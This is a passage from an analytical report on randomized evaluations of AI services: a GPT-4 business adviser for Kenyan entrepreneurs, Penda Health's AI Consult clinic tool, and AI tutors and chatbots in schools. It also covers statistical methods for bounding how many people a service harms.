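The average of the estimates for the two halves is (−0.09 + 0.19) ÷ 2 = 0.05, the same as the estimate for everyone. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent for weaker businesses and a gain of over 15 percent for stronger ones.

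The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, whose confidence interval includes zero. Gender and earlier use of ChatGPT made no detectable difference. The difference between stronger and weaker businesses is still significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.03), according to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues.

The spread of outcomes also suggests that the adviser helped some owners and hurt others. If it had affected everyone equally, the average would have changed but not the spread. Before the trial, the standard deviation of monthly revenue was 7 percent larger in the adviser group than in the control group, and afterwards it was 32 percent larger. This is only supporting evidence, because a few big businesses can greatly change a standard deviation.

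How strong the evidence looks depends on the version of the index. The researchers' plan listed four, and the results are weaker in the two that use a logarithm-like scale. Otis and colleagues argue that this scale gives far too much weight to businesses reporting zero, which is a good reason to prefer the other two.

### Does the average hide net harm?

An average near zero could mean that the adviser did nothing, or that it did a lot of good and a lot of harm. Here the gain to each stronger business was about twice the loss to each weaker one. If the effects on monthly profit matched those on the index, the gain was roughly KES 5,300 and the loss roughly KES 2,500. The adviser therefore did net harm only if a shilling lost by a weaker business counts for more than about twice as much as one gained by a stronger business. Many people would give the losses that much weight, because the weaker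 owners were earning much less.

The loss may also have been a larger share of profit than the researchers report. KES 2,500 is about 10 percent of the control group's average monthly profit, and below-median businesses presumably earned less than that average.

The researchers could identify the weaker owners beforehand because they had asked about profits and revenue, and any company offering such an adviser could ask the same questions. But few would have guessed that the weaker owners would lose, because earlier experiments with AI, on tasks such as writing and customer support, had found that the least skilled workers gained most. In their ethics section, Otis and colleagues write that the negative results "gave us pause".

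Past performance is also a rough guide to who will do worse with the adviser. The researchers used machine learning to divide the owners into a half likely to do worse with it and a half likely to do better. Above-median businesses made up roughly two-thirds of the half likely to do better and one-third of the other half, a gap of 34 percentage points. A rule that withheld the adviser from every below-median business would still give it to about a third of the owners likely to do worse, and it would exclude others who would have gained.

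### Choosing among two dozen suggestions

Weaker and stronger owners sent similar numbers of messages, asked about similar things and received similar advice. A model the researchers trained on the owners' questions did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Owners received about 24 suggestions each, on average, but the two groups acted on different ones. Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the adviser said they had cut prices or advertised, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

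This explanation is plausible but less certain than the result it explains. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder tasks, but they later dropped that idea. To find out how the adviser worked, they had also planned survey questions in advance on topics such as time management and innovation, but the answers showed no consistent pattern. Two months is also a short time to judge a discount or an advertisement, since the owner pays for it at once and new customers may come later.

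It's also unclear how new AI was to these owners. The appendix shows that 36 percent already used ChatGPT at least once a week, but the researchers' article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says that 80 percent had never used generative AI. These figures can't both be right. If the appendix is correct, many owners in the control group already had a similar adviser, and the trial measured the effect of adding one made for Kenya.

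GPT-4 is well behind today's models. If a newer adviser gives fewer bad suggestions, choosing badly among its suggestions should do less harm. Adding human coaches might also help, and David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence for it. He also said the service was "just a few tweaks away" from being positive for the overwhelming majority of users, but this trial can't support that prediction.

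Other groups are building similar services. Educate!, which trains young people to run businesses, says that incomes rose by 62 percent from before its bootcamp to after among those who also had coaching and support on its AI platform. There was no control group, so this figure is weak evidence of the AI's effect. In the trial by Otis and colleagues, average monthly profit in the control group rose by 28 percent, from KES 20,097 before the trial to KES 25,699 after it. Only one owner in the study mentioned the business guide when describing what had changed.

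Better evidence may come from two registered randomized trials in neighboring countries. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026) describes a trial in which entrepreneurs in Kampala use an AI mentor that focuses on understanding customers and creating demand. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana 2026) describes one in Tanzania that compares a voice-based AI assistant, a digital training course, both and neither. The researchers in Tanzania plan to measure borrowing as well as business skills.

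### A second check on the clinician's work

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and do much of what family doctors do elsewhere. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works in the background of the electronic medical record. When an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the system sends the notes to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is a warning the officer can ignore, and red opens a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes the final decision in every case.

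Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's rollout from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The researchers report 39,849 visits, although the two groups they compare add up to 39,579. They asked 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

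For each kind of error, the researchers report the relative fall and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. These two figures determine the error rate without the tool. If the error rate is p₀ without the tool and p₁ with it, the number of visits is N = 1 ÷ (p₀ − p₁) and the relative fall is r = (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀, so p₀ = 1 ÷ (rN).

| Kind of error | Relative fall | Visits to avoid one error | Implied rate without the tool | Implied rate with the tool |
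|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

These are useful improvements from a cheap tool, but they are hard to interpret because the doctors saw only the notes, and the tool comments on those notes. An officer who asked about a cough but didn't write it down would look careless until the tool prompted her to record it. History-taking errors fell the most, as one would expect if part of the effect came from fuller notes.

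The study measured the combined effect of the software and a management campaign. In the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as officers without it. Penda could compare the two groups because the tool also ran silently for officers who didn't have it. Managers then coached the officers who had the tool, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote it, and showed each officer how she ranked in acting on red alerts. The effect grew after that.

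All the officers with access to AI Consult who answered a survey said that it improved the care they gave, and 75 percent called the effect substantial. The benefit was less clear from patients' reports. Only 39 percent of patients answered follow-up calls about eight days after the visit. Among those who did, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

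### The randomized trial of patients' health

Four days after that study ended, a team that included three of the same researchers began a trial designed to measure patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

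The main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Interviewers who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each possible failure independently, and a third decided if they disagreed.

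Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranges from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

The raw and adjusted figures differ in direction, which can happen when a trial randomizes officers and their patients are spread unevenly across clinics. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while Zimmerman supplied 401 and 1,088. In a hypothetical case, treatment fails for 5 percent of control patients at one clinic and 1 percent at another, and the tool cuts both rates by a fifth. If officers with the tool see 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, and the control officers see the reverse, the overall failure rate is 3.2 percent with the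 tool and 2 percent without it, even though the tool helped at both clinics. Adjustment is therefore reasonable here, but a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

Unlike the earlier study, the trial followed up nearly everyone. It lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Those missing patients could still affect the comparison, because there were also few treatment failures and a patient in the hospital may not answer the phone.

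The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial assigned officers to new groups, so some control officers had probably just spent eleven weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that officers learned from it, as the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during their study. If that learning lasted, it would make the two groups more alike.

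### Why fewer errors needn't mean better health

Most people who visit a clinic recover regardless of what the clinician does. By the figures above, doctors found a treatment error in about half of visits, yet treatment failed for only about one patient in 50. Errors in the notes can therefore fall sharply without much change in patients' health.

By a rough calculation, the trial was too small to detect the fall in treatment failures that could be expected from the tool. Suppose that every treatment failure results from a treatment error and that the errors the tool prevents are as dangerous as the ones it misses. Then 13 percent fewer errors would mean 13 percent fewer failures, a fall from 20 to about 17.4 per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. A common rule of thumb puts the number of patients needed in each group at 16p(1 − p) ÷ δ²,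 where p is the average failure rate and δ is the difference to detect. Detecting a fall from 20 to 17.4 would therefore take about 43,000 patients in each group. Allowing for similar results among patients of the same officer, as the researchers did, raises the total for both groups to about 130,000.

The tool could do better than this if its red alerts catch the most dangerous errors, or worse if many failures are unrelated to treatment. The researchers' own estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

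Their other results are mixed. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes more highly when the officer had the tool. But when the researchers checked specific conditions, they found no significant improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, in malaria prescriptions, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, the results are consistent with the tool improving the written record more than the care.

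The clearest practical gain was a drop of about $0.15 per patient in spending on antibiotics, compared with a model cost of $0.04 per patient. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and running the system.

The effect may also have been small because officers often did not fully follow the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

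Harm is even harder to rule out than benefit. There were 33 hospitalizations and deaths during the trial. Reviewers attributed none of them to the tool, but the researchers warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Rare benefits are equally hard to detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. Catching such a defect could matter greatly to one family without visibly changing the results of a trial this size.

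### Who paid, and when the tools spread

| | Business adviser | Clinic rollout study | Clinic trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Universities and foundations (the 2024 draft also thanks Microsoft) | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Who ran and published it | Researchers at Berkeley and Harvard, who built the adviser | Penda and OpenAI | Researchers from Kenya and Britain and the nonprofit PATH, with Penda staff |
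| What they set out to measure | Revenue and profit, with a planned split by earlier performance | Errors, use of the tool and patients' reports | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Could they name the losers beforehand? | Roughly, from earlier revenue and profit | No group identified | No group identified, with few failures to compare |

OpenAI paid for the rollout study, chose the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect against some biases, but the study still needed an independent check. In the later trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the trial's researchers, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. Otis and Holtz, who studied the business adviser, were paid contractors at OpenAI by the time their paper was published.

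Penda relied on AI Consult without waiting for the trial, and its officers had used an earlier version since February 2024. After the rollout study, Korom told TIME, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." The infant's visit described by Michigan Public took place a few months before July 2026, around the time the trial was published or earlier. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so Penda didn't have to wait for device approval. Continuing was defensible for an inexpensive tool with no known serious harm, but the decision didn't depend on evidence that patients got better.

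Only people in the trial could use the business adviser, so the researchers learned about the losses before anyone could offer that version more widely. They could not restrict access to ChatGPT, which Kenyan business owners could already use.

Public accounts of the clinic trial put its secondary results first. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the British partners, announced the results under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) and gave the finding on patients' health only in the opening paragraph. Bilal Mateen of PATH, who led the trial's funding, was more direct, telling Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefit for patients "is much more challenging".

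The clinic trial tested whether the tool's effect differed by the patient's age, the patient's condition or the time of the visit, and found no differences. The business trial suggests that the effect may also depend on the skill of the person receiving the advice. Some officers may be worse than others at telling a good alert from a bad one, so the tool could harm their patients while helping others. Penda already calculates how often each officer leaves a red alert unresolved, and the rollout study produced ratings of officers' work without the tool. Researchers could use those records to group officers by earlier performance and compare treatment failures within each group. The groups would be small, so the comparison could detect only a large difference.

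## AI tutors and general chatbots: gains during use and effects afterwards

Students eventually have to take an exam without their AI tutor, whereas Penda's clinical officers can keep AI Consult open at every visit. A tutor can therefore seem helpful while students are using it and harmful afterwards. General chatbots such as ChatGPT raise a similar problem, because a month of conversation may affect someone differently from years of it. Both kinds of service have also spread so fast that it is getting hard for researchers to find people who don't use them.

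### Practice scores and exam scores in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. In the fall of 2023, about fifty math classes each had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Only the practice period differed between groups:

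- Control classes had their textbook and notes.
- "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window, much like ChatGPT, that ran on GPT-4.
- "GPT Tutor" classes had the same window, but with hidden instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

The table gives scores out of 100, with 95 percent margins of error.

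| | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +13.7 (±6.1) | −5.4 (±4.3) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +36.1 (±6.3) | −0.4 (±2.5) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. Both scores came from the same 90 minutes, so the effect reversed because students no longer had the tool. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented the loss, but its 127 percent gain in practice scores didn't help students on the exam. A company that recorded only practice scores would have concluded that both versions worked.

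GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51 percent of the time, but the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that students did not learn its mistakes. Its most common errors were logical ones, and students who had access to it did about as badly on an exam problem whether or not it tended to make such errors on the matching practice problem. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" The researchers conclude that students relied on the chatbot for answers and skipped the work that would have taught them something.

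Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Similarly, Kutchova's borrowers in Malawi were content while paying a late fee they didn't know about.

### An after-school program in Nigeria

In Nigeria, students who had practiced with a chatbot did better on tests they took without it. In the World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) held a lottery among students who had signed up at nine public schools in Benin City. The winners, typically 15 years old, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs on English topics with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the first prompt and kept them on task. The other students had only their normal classes.

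The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a paper test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, and 0.24 higher on its English section. On the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year, they scored 0.21 higher. The school exam result is more convincing because the researchers didn't design the exam.

Differences in design could explain why this result is so unlike Turkey's. The Nigerian winners got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, so an after-school class without AI might have helped them too. In Turkey every group practiced for the same length of time, so the chatbot could only replace work that students would otherwise have done. The subject may also matter, since students practice English by chatting in it but don't practice math by asking for the answer to a problem.

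Attrition is a concern, because 64 percent of the winners took the final test, compared with 50 percent of the losers. De Simone and colleagues report that the gains stay positive and significant after a standard correction, which trims scores from the group with less attrition until the two groups' test-taking rates match. This is a little surprising, because in the worst case the correction drops the top 22 percent of the winners' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, that lowers the winners' average by about 0.38 standard deviations, more than the whole gain. The gain also falls to 0.16 without the largest school.

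Students who had done better before the program gained more, as the stronger business owners did in Kenya. De Simone and colleagues project that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. That projection assumes each extra session would help as much as the earlier ones, which six weeks of data can't establish.

### Trials in ordinary courses

Newer trials have put AI tutors into regular lessons, with weaker results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy's practice site and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial math sessions. Khanmigo coached them without giving answers. Their math scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI. Almost everyone tried Khanmigo, but students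 messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a test of a course assistant with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in the fall of 2025. The researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add it to their courses. Where they could compare sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Nearly three-quarters of requests to the assistant asked for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to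 college.

The evidence on grades is weaker than the evidence on participation. Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and marginally significant. The 15 instructors in each group graded their own students, so a few strict graders could have affected the result. The university had wanted to know the effects before offering the assistant to all 40,000 of its students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

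Liu also studied Goblins, an AI math tutor used by 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. Usage was not randomized, so the difference may reflect keen students who practiced more and would have scored higher anyway.

In a laboratory experiment with 211 undergraduates, the gains from using AI lasted at least a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying a technical topic and writing an essay scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test that day. They were also more likely to break the rules on that test. A week later, without AI, they still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher.

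The randomized results without AI, or at the end of a course, look like this:

| Tool | Comparison group | When measured | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, Turkey | Same practice time with textbook and notes | Same session | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor, Turkey | Same practice time with textbook and notes | Same session | −0.01 |
| Copilot, Nigeria | Normal classes, no extra sessions | After six weeks | +0.31 (school exam +0.21) |
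| Any AI tool, laboratory | Same task with traditional resources | One week later | +0.21 |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual remedial math | Over a school year | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Course assistant, Maryland | Same course without the assistant | Final grade | −0.37 |

Study length alone doesn't explain the pattern. The two clear losses came from tools that let students avoid their usual work, and the largest gain came from a program that added teacher-supervised work. But the studies differ in many other ways, and only the Turkish trial compared two designs of the same tool.

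Some claims that AI matches human tutors also depend on how a match is defined. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutoring gave equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It counts gains as equivalent if they differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, a margin larger than Khanmigo's whole effect.

Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal papers in November, up from 20 in March. The earlier edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found that tools with teaching safeguards showed more promise than general chatbots. The November review is less encouraging. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, reports that most AI tools don't help students learn and that educational ones aren't necessarily better than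 general chatbots.

### Losses that grow over months

The longest follow-up covers AI tools that students chose for themselves. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of school records on 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used AI, and about 80 percent had used it. The researchers compared changes in these students' scores with changes in the scores of students who had never used AI.

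Homework scores rose by 18 percent, and the time spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Scores on monthly closed-book exams hardly changed in the first month but were 20 percent lower after six months. Scores on high school and college entrance exams fell by 24 and 18 percent, respectively, but the full drop took about two years. Those exams cover several years of material, so at first most of the questions were on things students had learned before they had AI. A one-month trial of the same tools would have shown higher homework scores and almost no drop in exam scores.

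About four in five users finished their homework much faster than even the quickest non-users and then did badly on exams, which suggests that the AI was doing the homework for them. Users who spent as much time on homework as non-users scored only slightly lower on exams.

The estimated loss is so large that it is hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20 percent loss is close to the 17 percent loss in Turkey, but theirs is 1.4 standard deviations and the Turkish loss was 0.19. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. Averaging across subjects makes the standard deviation smaller, which makes the loss look larger. Measured within a subject, the loss is about half as large, but that is still more than three times the Turkish loss.

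Some of the fall could have causes other than AI use. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* raises the possibility that a parent's absence might lead a student both to start using AI and to fall behind. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users in their sample had a fall that large over six months. Students may also have misremembered when they started using AI, and those whose grades had slipped might have dated the start to the slip. Still, the change in behavior is real, because the homework platform recorded the drop in completion times.

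In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Cosyn, Kurd-Misto and Rismanchian used records from ALEKS, a math platform, to compare kinds of problems instead of comparing AI users with non-users. Word problems are easier to paste into a chatbot than graphing problems. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graphing problems by 27 percent among college students and 31 percent among high school students. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the share of word problems students got right on supervised placement tests fell from about 80 percent to about 60 percent, while unsupervised scores rose. Scores on graphing problems didn't fall.

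This design rules out explanations that would affect all math equally, such as the pandemic. But it can't show who used AI, and it would miss any harm that also spread to graphing problems.

### Four weeks of conversation with ChatGPT

Researchers can measure the effects of AI tutors with students' test scores, but they have no comparable measure for general chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how chatbots affect people's social lives. The study came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, and four of its eleven authors were from OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or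 free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

Random assignment supports only some of the findings. The figures in the table are points on scales that run from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5, except for socializing, which runs from 0 to 5.

| Finding | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text | Randomized |
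| Voice users were less lonely (−0.03 to −0.04) and less dependent (−0.07 to −0.11) than text users who spent the same time | Mode randomized, time not |
| People given personal topics were lonelier (+0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than people with a free choice who spent the same time | Topic randomized, time not |
| People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people | Correlation only |
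| Across all groups, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly (−0.02 each) | No comparison group |

The finding about heavy use is the most worrying, but loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this doesn't account for events during the month, such as a breakup, that raised both loneliness and chatbot use.

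The results in the middle rows are also less reliable. The mode changed how long people talked, so adjusting for time can undo part of the randomization. Someone who talks for six minutes by text may be an unusually keen user, while someone who talks that long with the engaging voice may be average. Comparing them mixes the effect of the voice with differences between the people.

All of these effects are small. The 0.04-point difference in loneliness, for example, is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't be used to estimate net harm, which requires a comparison with people who didn't use it. Research in schools adds little, since Fesler and colleagues found that causal studies had largely not examined students' emotional and social development.

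### Effects on a billion users

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At that scale, an effect too rare for a trial to detect can still harm many people. If regular use caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000, 120,000 people would be affected. A trial with 981 participants would have a 9 percent chance of including even one of them. If no participant had a crisis, the trial could rule out only rates above about 0.3 percent, or 3.7 million users.

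Some people would have a crisis without using a chatbot, so a single case is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. If the usual rate is one in 10,000 and the chatbot doubles it, a trial would need about 240,000 people in each group to detect the increase, by the sample-size rule used above for the clinic trial.

Tiny average effects can also matter for many people. Suppose 10 percent of users are lonely enough to need help, and loneliness follows a bell curve. An increase of 0.04 points in average loneliness, the size of one of the differences in the table, would raise the share to about 10.9 percent, or 11 million more people. A decrease of the same size would help about as many.

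Fewer and fewer people can serve as a comparison group. In the Chinese county, about 5,400 students had never used AI by June 2025, or about 11 in a class of 55. If use reached 95 percent, fewer than three per class would remain. They would also be unrepresentative, and students from the poorest households were already less likely to start using AI.

Randomization doesn't fully solve this problem, because people in the control group can use AI on their own. The control classes in Turkey had no devices in 2023, but in Maryland two years later, students without the course assistant could presumably open ChatGPT, as the control group in the Kenyan business trial could. A trial of ChatGPT itself would face the same difficulty. Nearly half of the people in Fang and colleagues' study already used it at least a few times a week, and telling a control group to stop would measure the effect of giving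 it up, which may differ from the effect of never having started.

Widespread AI use can also affect people who don't use it, and then even a good comparison of users with non-users gives the wrong total effect. Suppose AI lowers its users' exam scores by 10 points. If teachers slow down for the whole class and non-users lose 4 points too, the gap between the groups is only 6 points, and a study would understate the harm. A study can also overstate the harm. College places are limited, so when users' scores fall, some non-users win places they would otherwise have missed. Comparing admissions would count each of those places twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other, although the total number of students admitted hasn't changed.

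Strömberg and colleagues looked for such spillovers. The exam scores of students who never used AI didn't depend on how many of their classmates used it, and results were similar on county-wide exams, which individual teachers can't make easier for their own classes. These are good checks for effects within a class or school, but they can't detect a change that reached every school in the county at once, such as teachers everywhere assigning different homework because they expect students to use AI.

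## How an evaluation can miss net harm, and designs that catch it

Researchers can miss net harm if they stop too soon, lose touch with the people a service hurt, study too few people or measure the wrong outcome. For example, a one-month study of AI use in the Chinese county would have ended too soon to detect it. The table compares eight studies on these points. "Share reached" means the share of the people the researchers set out to study who appear in the main results.

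| Study | Population | Comparison | Main outcome | Follow-up | Share reached | Harm it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, M-Shwari | Customers near the credit score cutoff | Just approved and just rejected | Giving up an expense after a shock | 18 months or more | 69% | Default listing, worry about debt |
| Brailovskaya and colleagues, Kutchova | Customers near the cutoff | Just eligible and just ineligible | Satisfaction with finances, financial security | Up to 9 months | 70% | Lower income or spending |
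| Björkegren and colleagues, Nigerian app | New users of the app | Approved at random and approved by score | Mood, spending, coping with shocks | 3 months | 3% | Debt trouble that comes later |
| Chen and colleagues, Tala | Applicants the model rejected | Approved at random and matched rejected applicants | Phone data, stated income and work | 5 months | 12% | Harm to defaulters |
| Narayanan and colleagues, rate cap | M-Shwari customers | Before and after the cap | Borrowing, and welfare inferred from it | 46 days | All, from bank records | Anything that happened after borrowing |
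| Otis and colleagues, business adviser | Small business owners | Adviser or business guides, at random | Revenue and profit | 2 months | 97% | Sales taken from competitors |
| Agweyu and colleagues, clinic tool | Clinic patients | Officers with and without the tool, at random | Treatment failure | 14 days | 96% | Rare deaths, slow illnesses |
| De Simone and colleagues, Copilot lessons | Students who signed up | Lottery winners and losers | Test scores | 6 weeks | 64% of winners, 50% of losers | Weaker skills months later |

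The studies that reached nearly everyone in their samples followed people for two months or less. The M-Shwari and Kutchova studies lasted longer, but each missed about 30 percent of its sample.

### How many people lose

Even a trial that reached everyone and measured the right outcome would show only the average effect, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the service. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which half of the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over everyone who would have ignored the old version and put off everyone who would have clicked on it.

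When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether someone is satisfied with her finances, there are four kinds of people. Some are satisfied with or without the service, and some are dissatisfied either way. A share g are satisfied only if they have the service, so they gain from it. A share h are satisfied only if they don't have it, so they lose. If p₀ is the share of people satisfied without the service and p₁ is the share satisfied with it, then

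p₁ − p₀ = g − h

A trial measures the left side. Adding 10 points to both g and h would leave it unchanged, so even an enormous trial can't measure h. It can set limits, though. Everyone who loses would be satisfied without the service, so h can't exceed p₀. They are also dissatisfied with it, so h can't exceed 1 − p₁. And if satisfaction falls overall, h must be at least as large as the fall. Together, these give

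max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Kallus proves that no method can set tighter limits from these two averages alone.

In Malawi, 55 percent of people without access to Kutchova were satisfied with their finances, and the estimate for people with access was 67 percent. The share of people whom access made dissatisfied therefore lies between 0 and 33 percent. Brailovskaya and colleagues don't report this range, which is a calculation from their averages. The two extremes look like this, per 100 people:

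| | Nobody loses | As many lose as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied either way | 55 | 22 |
| Satisfied only with access (gain) | 12 | 45 |
| Satisfied only without access (lose) | 0 | 33 |
| Dissatisfied either way | 33 | 0 |

The right-hand column is hard to believe because it would mean that access changed the answers of 78 people in 100, when only 34 in 100 borrowed. If access affects only people who borrow, g + h is at most 34 points. Since g − h is 12 points, h is at most 11 points, or about a third of borrowers. The 12-point estimate has a margin of error of 8 points, so the limit on h could be anywhere from 7 to 15 points.

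Splitting customers into groups can also narrow the range for the share who lost. Suppose half are farmers, whose satisfaction rises from 30 to 60 percent, and half are salaried workers, whose satisfaction falls from 80 to 74 percent. The overall figures are still 55 and 67 percent. But at least 6 percent of the salaried workers, or 3 percent of all customers, must have lost, and the upper limit on the share of all customers who lost falls from 33 to 28 percent.

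Kallus used this method on a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, public job counseling or private job counseling. Moving everyone from the private program to the public one would have slightly raised the share who found work within six months, and from the averages alone, the share harmed could have been zero. When Kallus added information about people from before the experiment, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for chance. The change would therefore have kept some people from finding work in that time. The method can't identify those people, but Kallus suggests looking first at groups whose average effect is negative, as it was for the weaker business owners in Kenya.

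*Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) points out that when the outcome is an amount of money, most people can lose from a service with a positive average effect. If 60 people each lose KES 50 and 40 people each gain KES 200, the gains total KES 8,000 and the losses KES 3,000, for an average gain of KES 50 per person. Whether that is a success depends partly on whether the 40 could compensate the 60, which a loan app has no way to arrange.

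The limits can be wide even when the average effect is large. In the Mexican pawnshop trial, required monthly payments cut the cost of borrowing by 19 percent on average. Without further assumptions, DiTraglia and colleagues could show only that at least 28 percent of borrowers paid less. They then used machine learning to estimate the average effect for groups of borrowers with similar survey answers, and only 1 percent of borrowers were in a group that the payments seemed to hurt. Both results can be true because a group that gains on average can include people who lose.

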